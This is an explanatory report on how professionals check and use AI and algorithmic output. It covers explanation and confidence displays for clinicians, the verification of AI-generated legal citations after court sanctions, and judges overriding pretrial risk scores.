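The radiology and dermatology trials also differed in ways that give good reason to expect different results. Asking GPT-4 to reason changed its diagnoses in the radiology trial, whereas in the dermatology trial it could only justify an answer that another model had already chosen. The radiology cases included symptoms and history, so a radiologist could check whether a step in the reasoning matched the facts. The primary care physicians in the dermatology trial had only a photograph, and it is hard for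 someone who can rarely name a skin disease to judge whether a rash fits its description. The radiologists were also working in their own field and had an average of nearly 14 years' experience.

Beginners are in the worst position to use AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones were not significantly better than no explanation.

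### Heat maps

A *heat map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. It can show that an AI based a pneumonia diagnosis on a label in the corner of an X-ray. But if the AI used the right shadow but misclassified it, the map highlights the shadow just as it would for a correct answer.

Early results for heat-map explanations were disappointing. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about nine percentage points with heat maps and by over 11 without them. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heat map alone didn't improve radiologists' accuracy, but adding a figure for the AI's certainty raised it by 2.8%. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive because the colour lay mostly around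 the edge of a tumour, and they were used to looking at the tumour itself.

A newer experiment in *European Radiology* was much more favourable. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

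| Radiologists misled by altered ratings | AI only | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's rating first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Rated the mammogram first, then saw the AI's | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Halving these errors would be a big improvement, but the heat maps may not have caused all of it. The heat-map round always came last, at least a month after the previous one, so the radiologists may have remembered some cases or grown warier of the AI. The researchers also created the errors artificially, by altering the AI's ratings. If the heat maps still showed what the AI had originally detected, they could contradict the altered ratings in a way that they wouldn't when the AI had really misread the image. A fairer test would use the AI's own mistakes and show half of the radiologists the heat maps first.

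### Coloured confidence signals

Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in ChatGPT's advice in their first trial, have since tested a way to warn doctors about such errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light.

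According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the percentage was the average of their ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60%, 75% and 90% would average 75% and turn the light red.

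Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gain was about 15 points on each of them. This is the best evidence so far that a display can help doctors resist wrong advice from an LLM, but the trial was small and can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure.

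Doctors also need to know what happens when the signal is wrong, as when a green light appears beside a bad recommendation or a red light beside a good one. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, but the trial's abstract gives only the average across all six cases. That average could hide harm from misleading lights, like the harm from seemingly supportive citations in the CORA study.

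Misleading lights may also be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models were checking for mistakes that someone else had made. When ChatGPT makes a real error, the other models might make it too, and all three could then rate it with high confidence. GPT-5.1 was also rating recommendations from its own product. Before a hospital installs such lights, it should count how often each colour appears beside the tool's own errors.

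### What a stated probability should mean

A stated probability is *calibrated* if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. A hospital can check this by grouping past answers by their stated confidence, as in this invented example:

| AI's stated confidence | Answers | AI right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% |
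| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

This AI is overconfident at every level. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of the cases in each row and follows the AI whenever its stated confidence is above 75%. The doctor would follow it in the top two rows and get 810 of the 1,000 cases right. A doctor who knew the AI's actual accuracy in each row would follow it only in the top row and get 825 right.

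The stated figures are still useful because the AI's more confident answers are more often right, and the hospital can correct the figures by showing 90%, 70% and 50% instead. If the AI gave 76% for every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 760 of the 1,000, but the figure would not help doctors decide which answers to trust.

Calibration can also look fine overall but fail for particular kinds of patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes tests by Maximin Lange and colleagues in which an LLM made a confident recommendation for a patient unlike those in its training data and gave it the same confidence score as a recommendation for a textbook case.

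*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Showing how the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when it was wrong but confident, while stating its overall accuracy did not. If the same is true of doctors, the general accuracy figure in Qazi and colleagues' trial probably contributed less than the coloured lights.

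An AI's accuracy figure for similar cases needs to be based on enough of them to be reliable. An AI that was right about 14 of 20 similar patients has a record of 70%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

### Which display suits which user

| User | Display with the best support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Lay person, where a missed disease is dangerous | Prediction and confidence, without an LLM explanation | LLM explanations gave the highest average accuracy |
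| Medical student | Prediction without an explanation, after the student has answered | Few studies of beginners |
| Doctor outside their specialty | Prediction and confidence | The advantage over an LLM explanation could be chance |
| Specialist with facts to check the reasoning against | Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis, instead of a ranked list | The AI was also right more often in this format |

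Heat maps aren't in the table because the favourable evidence comes from only six radiologists. A record of the AI's results on similar patients would be worth adding for any clinician if the hospital has enough such patients.

The best display may also depend on whether the clinician and the AI agree. Xu and colleagues suggest showing a short rationale in routine cases, and similar images or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. They didn't test this, but it would give clinicians more to read only when the extra information could change a decision. Clinicians would also have to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

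## Checking AI research and drafts in legal practice

Checking AI legal research is often easier than doing the research unaided, because finding a useful case may take hours while confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes longer because someone has to read it, and finding the cases that an AI memo left out can take as long as the original research.

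### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

An authority that doesn't exist needs no further checking, so it makes sense to do the quick checks first.

| Check | What software can do | What a lawyer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the authority exist? | Match the name, court, date and citation against a legal database | Look into any mismatch |
| 2. Is the quotation exact? | Compare the words with the text of the judgment | Read the surrounding passage |
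| 3. Does it hold what the draft claims? | Flag claims that look doubtful | Read the judgment |
| 4. Is it still good law? | List later decisions that overrule or criticise it | Decide whether they affect the point at issue |
| 5. What adverse authority is missing? | Suggest candidates | Search independently and decide which cases matter |

For the first check, all the details have to match. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the federal appeals judge Elrod (2026) recalls an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, whose citation led to a different case. Even finding a case's text in a database has not always proved that the case was real. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a judge attached the invented opinion to a ruling in 2023, and the two major American databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then briefly carried its full text with links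 to other invented cases. Both databases now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented authorities.

The second check requires reading the source as well as comparing the text. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense et al* (2026), a lawyer quoted an earlier decision as holding that a court reviewing an agency's action is limited to the record the agency had before it. The earlier court had written that review is "typically" limited to that record, then explained that suits under the National Environmental Policy Act are different because they challenge the adequacy of the record itself. Software would detect that the words didn't match, but a lawyer who only corrected the wording could still miss the exception.

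The third check requires reading the judgment to find out who won, on what ground, and whether the passage is the court's own reasoning or its summary of a party's argument. AI can help decide which cases to read first. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has built an automated reference checker that he reports found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations in a Kansas filing the court had not examined for them. But a clean result from such a checker doesn't replace reading the case. Physicians in the CORA study often abandoned correct answers when a real, relevant citation only seemed to support a wrong one, and a checker could make the same mistake.

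For the fourth check, lawyers use a *citator*, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision. A court may overrule a case on one question and leave the rest standing, so a case with a red flag may still be useful.

The fifth check is for omissions. A lawyer should start again from the legal question, without the memo's search terms, and look for courts that considered the memo's main cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Professional conduct rules also require lawyers to disclose some adverse authority to the court.

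Statements about the facts need checking too. In the *Fletcher* appeal, a lawyer wrote that nobody had served a formal sanctions motion, although the opponent had served one. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT invented police testimony in the New Mexico case. A citation checker that searches only case law would find neither mistake.

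### Why a sample of citations is not enough

Suppose that 1% of the citations in AI-assisted drafts are wrong and that the errors are unrelated. The chance that a brief with 30 citations contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

If a lawyer checks ten of a brief's 30 citations at random and finds nothing wrong, there is still an 18% chance that the other 20 contain an error. If exactly one of the 30 is bad, checking ten will find it only one time in three.

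Errors often come in groups. Elrod's court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a single reply brief. Checking a small sample would almost certainly expose a brief that bad, and one wrong citation is a good reason to distrust all the others. But a clean sample doesn't rule out one or two errors elsewhere in the brief.

Checking every citation also leaves some risk. If a lawyer catches nine errors in ten, the chance that at least one error remains in the 30-citation brief falls from 26% to 3%. At ten minutes per citation, checking takes five hours, which a firm should subtract from the time it thinks AI has saved.

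### From Mata v. Avianca to October 2026

Roberto Mata's lawyers cited seven nonexistent cases, including *Varghese*, when he sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. His suit was the first widely reported case of its kind. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Castel (2023) imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the lawyers and their firm.

Charlotin has since compiled a public database of such decisions from around the world. It covers rulings that discuss AI use more than in passing and in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Many entries concern people representing themselves, and some record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

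Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October 2026. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States, and 587 of those involved lawyers.

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The monthly rate in 2026 was more than double that of 2025. More lawyers were using AI and courts had learned to look for its mistakes, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers became twice as careless. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed.

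The database also can't show which lawyers are most likely to make these mistakes. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 of the American lawyer cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. About half were solo practices. Small firms may have less help with checking, but they also file many cases, and Pfefferkorn didn't compare their share of the errors with their share of all filings.

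Using a product made for lawyers doesn't rule out mistakes. Of the 587 entries Vaquill examined, 117 named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a legal product such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. These counts don't show which tools make the most mistakes, because the database doesn't record how often lawyers used each one safely.

Elrod wrote that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. But courts were still catching many invented cases. In an early 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 19 of the 20 lawyer entries dated 10 to 23 January included at least one fabricated case, and nine included a false quotation or a misrepresentation. Invented cases are the easiest errors to detect, so the database probably understates the others,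 and Elrod may be right about the errors lawyers make.

Large penalties are unusual. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. It also describes a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an Illinois firm and partner who had to pay their opponents $59,500. By October 2026, the largest amount in an American lawyer's case was over $110,000, according to Vaquill, but the median among the 158 entries with a dollar figure was $3,000, within the judge's range.

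### What failed in three 2026 filings

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years' experience who was appealing a drug defendant's sentence. A staff member uploaded case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

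They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited authorities, although the authorities were real. The lawyer had also said that a court reversed an increase in a defendant's sentence, when it had upheld the increase. In another case, the court had thrown out a similar increase, but because of a counting rule unrelated to the new appeal.

Checking only whether the authorities existed would have found none of these errors. Comparing the quotations with the sources would have exposed three, and reading the two decisions would have exposed the rest. Six hours of work on the draft included neither check, because a lawyer can improve a paragraph without opening the case it relies on. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal, refused payment for the appeal and ordered new briefs, so the client had to wait longer for a decision.

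In Delaware, a firm's policy and two human checkers failed to prevent similar errors. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, describes a brief from Richards, Layton & Finger that contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The day after the opponents pointed them out, the firm filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. One cited decision supposedly recognised that company managers almost always have financial stakes aligned with their companies, but it concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contained no such principle.

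Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the partner who signed the brief containing the errors chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and ran its trial of an AI search tool, Perplexity Enterprise, which the firm had not yet cleared for wider use. The partner used it to help draft and condense arguments, then had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations. After they finished, the partner filed the brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations.

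The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. In November 2026, the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 but spared the firm because of these safeguards. The safeguards may have been reasonable, but they still let the partner file the brief without anyone checking the final text against the cases.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had a similar failure in April 2026, and the opposing lawyers found the errors. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reports that they were in an emergency motion, where time pressure makes careful checking less likely. According to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm acknowledged in a letter to the judge that its staff had not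 followed its AI policy and that its ordinary citation review had missed both the AI's errors and others that seemed to be partly manual.

A firm could make skipped checks easier to spot by requiring a list of every citation in the final draft, with the passage that supports it and the name of the lawyer who read it. If a later edit changed a legal claim, a lawyer would have to check the citation for that claim again. This is untested, but a policy that only tells someone to "review" the output makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has read the cases.

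A lawyer who discovers a faulty citation after filing needs to recheck the whole argument as well as the citation. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up. It also quotes the Ninth Circuit's instruction to "immediately alert the court and opposing counsel of the error and disclose its source".

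### Error rates of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurements, which UNC Law Library and the Sixth Circuit both cite. The researchers put about 200 questions to three legal research tools that used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and to GPT-4 without RAG. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source for a claim the source didn't support.

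Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4 on about 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but was far from eliminating them.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of 17%, but they weren't equally useful. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to over 60%. A tool can keep its hallucination rate low by declining to answer, so a firm comparing products also needs to know how often each one answers accurately.

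These rates are for whole answers, each of which may contain several claims. If a typical answer made five claims with unrelated errors, a 17% error rate per answer would mean that just under 4% of claims were wrong. A brief with 30 unchecked claims would then have about a 67% chance of containing an error, compared with 26% in the earlier example. Some of the questions were also built on false premises, which makes them harder than much everyday research, so the rates don't apply directly to ordinary work.

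The researchers tested the tools in 2024, and vendors have since changed the underlying models. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers working without AI, all answering US legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. The score covered each answer's sources and presentation as well as its accuracy, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. None of the specialist products came from Westlaw or Lexis.

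The comparison still shows that research without AI contains errors too. It supports using AI to find an answer, but a tool that scores 78% gets enough wrong that a lawyer has to read the cases before relying on them in court.

### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the first randomised trial of legal work with a modern LLM, is now mainly of historical interest. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students draft a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, using GPT-4 for some of the tasks and not for others. GPT-4 cut the time each task took by between about 12% (the memo) and 32% (the contract). It improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and weaker students gained the most.

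Schwarcz and colleagues tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, published in 2026. They assigned 127 law students to complete six tasks with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that uses RAG. o1-preview is designed to work through a problem in steps before answering, but it had no access to a case database.

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
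| Quality | Better than without AI | Better than without AI, with deeper analysis |
| Significant productivity gains | About 38% to 115% | About 34% to 140% |
| Hallucinations | About as many as without AI | More than without AI |

Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with the largest gains in complex ones, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. Productivity here means the quality of work relative to the time it took. A gain of 100% could mean the same quality in half the time, or better work with less time saved, so a firm can't treat these figures as hours saved.

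The quality results are more encouraging than those for GPT-4 and suggest that the gains now extend beyond speed. The model that deepened the students' analysis also introduced more false material, while the tool with retrieval didn't noticeably add to the errors students made unaided. It would be sensible to combine reasoning with retrieval, as many newer products do, but this trial did not test the combination.

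Vincent's hallucination result seems at odds with the rates Magesh and colleagues measured. Magesh's team counted errors in the tools' output, whereas Schwarcz's team counted those left in the students' finished work, after students may have removed some. The tasks and tools also differed. The trial therefore shows that people can use a retrieval tool without submitting noticeably more false material, but it doesn't show that the tool's own answers were free of it.

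The participants were students completing set tasks, with no real client and no opponent to challenge their citations. A practising lawyer might check more carefully because a mistake could lead to a sanction, or less carefully because of other deadlines. The researchers also knew what each task required, while a lawyer with a new client may first have to work out what the legal problem is. The results are good evidence for using AI on a first draft, but they give little support for skipping any of the five checks.

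### Document review by classifier

Lawyers already let a machine make most of the decisions about which documents are relevant in some lawsuits. Parties to an American lawsuit have to hand over relevant documents when the other side asks for them, and a large case may involve a million emails and files. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from the labels to score the rest. Lawyers usually read the high-scoring documents before handing them over, but they defer to the classifier on most of the low-scoring ones, which nobody reads.

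Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared technology-assisted document review with review by lawyers and others who read every document. A federal court in New York approved the technology-assisted method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

| | Technology-assisted review | People reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77% | 59% |
| Precision | 85% | 32% |

*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. *Precision* is the share of selected documents that are relevant. The comparison used two of the most successful technology-assisted efforts in a research competition, one of which Cormack had worked on, so the average product may have done worse. It still showed that having a person read every document should not be treated as a perfect standard.

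Lawyers check a classifier's work by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded, which they call an *elusion test*. The calculation has two steps:

missed documents ≈ (relevant documents in sample ÷ sample size) × documents discarded

recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + missed documents)

In a hypothetical case, a review finds 30,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000 others. Lawyers read a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six that are relevant. That is 0.4%, which implies that the review missed about 3,600 relevant documents. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore about 30,000 ÷ 33,600, or 89%.

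The estimate is rough because the sample contained only six relevant documents. The true number missed could plausibly be from about 1,300 to 7,800, which would put recall between 79% and 96%. If the lawyers read 6,000 discarded documents and found 24 relevant ones, the estimate would still be 89%, but the plausible range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. The parties can decide whether that precision is worth reading another 4,500 documents.

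The 0.4% figure means little without the number of relevant documents the review found. If it had found only 3,600, the same sample would imply that it had missed half of all the relevant documents. A party that reports only the low rate of relevant documents among those discarded could make a poor search look excellent.

The test also depends on how accurately people label the sample. If they overlooked three relevant documents besides the six they found, counting those three would raise the estimate of missed documents to 5,400 and lower recall to 85%. Giving the same sample to a second reviewer who can't see the first one's labels would expose some of these mistakes.

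Sampling works here because the law generally expects a reasonable search for documents, not a perfect one. Missing 3,600 of 33,600 relevant documents may be acceptable if most of the missed documents repeat what is in the ones that were found. A lawyer who signs a brief, however, vouches for each legal claim in it, and one invented case can lead to a sanction even if the other 29 citations are sound.

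The calculation gives every missed document equal weight, but one missing email might decide the case. Lawyers can look at what the six missed documents have in common, such as an unusual file type or a code name the classifier never learned, and then search the discarded pile for more like them. They may also want a person to check anything that could be confidential lawyer-client advice before it goes to the other side, because disclosing it accidentally can do more harm than leaving out an ordinary relevant document.

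## Judging with risk scores and drafting assistants

Judges use two kinds of tool. Risk scores predict what a defendant will do, and American courts have used them for years when deciding whom to release before trial. LLM assistants are newer and help with research and drafting. An LLM's mistakes are often visible in the text, such as when an order cites a case that doesn't exist, but a court may never find out whether a judge was right to override a risk score.

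### From a risk score to a recommendation

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. The judge may accept a promise to return, require regular check-ins, set *money bail* (a deposit the defendant must pay to get out) or order detention. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released.

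*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a typical tool from a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. The total for the risk of a new arrest runs from 0 to 30, and the tool converts it into a score from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for the roughly 16% of defendants who score 6 and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins.

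To turn a risk score into a recommendation, the designers have to choose the score above which the tool recommends jail. That choice is a value judgment, because it depends on how bad they think it is to jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with releasing someone who commits a crime. A judge who weighs those harms differently can agree with the score and still reject the recommendation.

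The scores are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges therefore have plenty of room to improve on the scores. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city tried to do so, overriding 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

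### Why overrides are hard to grade

Courts see what released defendants do but not what detained ones would have done, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge detains 20 of them and releases the other 80, of whom 12 fail by missing court or being arrested again. If the judge had followed the tool and released all 100, there would have been 12 failures if none of the 20 failed and 32 if they all did. The failure rate was 15% among the people the judge released and could have been from 12% to 32% under the tool, so the records don't show which was better.

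The same uncertainty affects real data. When Angelova and colleagues tried best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. Detained defendants might not have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score left out.

### Overrides by 62 bail judges

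Angelova and colleagues got a much narrower answer by using the city's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Their method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants at or below a certain risk score. For each judge, find the share released and the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again.
2. Use the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in this group. For example, if misconduct is 14% for judges who release 80% and 15% for judges who release 90%, it would be about 16% for a judge who released them all. This is the algorithm's misconduct rate if the court released everyone up to that score.
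3. Repeat this for other scores, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cut-off that releases the same share of defendants.

The effect of a judge's overrides is then:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Holding the release rate fixed separates leniency from skill. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but releases more of them gets a result of zero.

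The study covered 37,855 cases. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. The two groups of judges were also similar in age, politics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their better decisions seem to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on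 an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

This is good evidence that most overrides in that city did harm, at least as measured by misconduct. The explanation for the successful 10% has weaker support because it rests on about six judges. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the six, so a court couldn't use them to decide which judges should be free to override. It could still teach all its judges which facts are worth an override. As with Meehl's broken leg, the fact has to be missing from the score and strongly predictive.

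### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favorable result for the algorithm. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release people on a promise to return or require cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used risk tool based on age and criminal history, and its recommendation. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

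Random assignment gets around part of the missing-outcomes problem. The cases with and without the PSA should include about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble. If the judge released ten more of those people with the PSA, the judge must also have needlessly imposed cash bail on ten fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in both kinds of error without knowing what each person given cash bail would have done.

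Seeing the PSA made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't clearly change the number of wrong decisions. The judge still went against it in roughly 30% of cases. The PSA wasn't used alone to decide any group of cases, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Even so, following its recommendations every time would clearly have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

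### How both results can be true

When comparing judges with algorithms, Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still make worse recommendations because its cut-off is too strict. In this invented example, 250 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released without cash bail.

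| | Given cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 250 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Tool, at its own cut-off | 400 | 245 | 95 | 340 |

The tool makes fewer errors than the judge when both give cash bail to 250 people, but more errors than the judge when it uses its own cut-off. If a new arrest counts as twice as bad as a needless cash bail, the tool does better than the judge at its own cut-off, with a weighted error total of 435 compared with the judge's 450.

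The Wisconsin result depends on this choice too. The judge was clearly better than the PSA alone if a needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive, but the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting.

The settings also differed. One judge in Wisconsin might have been as good as the best 10% in the mid-Atlantic city. The mid-Atlantic tool was built and updated on local defendants, and the judges there usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything else.

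The choice of outcome is a less likely explanation. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted only new arrests in their main results, while Angelova and colleagues also counted missed court dates. But Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked at each outcome separately.

The mid-Atlantic judges always had the score, so that study can't show whether seeing it helped them. The Wisconsin trial tested this and found no clear benefit. A court could reasonably conclude from the two studies that giving judges a score and letting them decide how to use it is unlikely to achieve much.

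### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it gives the judge no new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, the state began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no such recommendation, so Albright could use them for comparison.

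Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for the low and moderate groups. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, since the new policy also required them to consider those levels. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges had little need of an algorithm to see that these people were low risk.

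Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the official recommendation could share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this explanation well, but they don't show the judges' motives, and some judges may have just treated the recommendation as an instruction. Either way, the designers' choice of cut-off matters a great deal. A court that only wants to inform its judges could show them the score without a recommendation.

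A recommendation could also give judges cover for detaining someone. A judge who releases a person against a recommendation to detain takes all the blame if the release goes wrong, so the judge has a reason to follow the recommendation even when there is good evidence against it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research and concluded that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the Wisconsin trial. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools lowered the odds of incarceration by 37%. That would cut an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%, which isn't a small change, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. "Modest" is a fair summary of the average effect so far, but Albright's study, which the review doesn't cover, shows that an official recommendation can have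 a large effect on what judges do.

The review found little sign that judges defer to risk scores too much. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations shrank over time, whereas the American radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI's alerts. Neither trend shows whether people got better at choosing when to agree.

### Values that no risk score measures

The most important objection to grading judges against a risk score is that they have to consider more than risk. They also sentence offenders to punish them in proportion to the crime and to deter others. A score that predicts new arrests doesn't measure how much punishment a burglary deserves, so a judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call such unmeasured aims *omitted payoffs*.

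The objection has less force for bail in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the comparison at equal release rates accounted for judges' general leniency. It didn't account for a judge who took a greater risk with particular defendants, such as those caring for small children. However, the results were similar across groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. Wanting to spare a family hardship can explain some lenient overrides, but not detaining people because they live in another state.

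Fairness between groups also involves a choice of values, which more data can't settle. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another would be arrested again, and a tool has 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity in both. In each group, the tool wrongly flags 20% of the people who wouldn't be arrested again. But 67% of the people it flags in the first group would be arrested again, compared with 43% in the second, so "high risk" means different things for the two groups. Changing the cut-offs to equalize these percentages would make the error rates unequal, so a court has to choose which kind of equality to prefer.

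Scores that predict new arrests have a related flaw, because a new arrest isn't the same as a new crime and the number of arrests depends partly on where the police patrol. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore have more confidence in studies that measure missed court dates.

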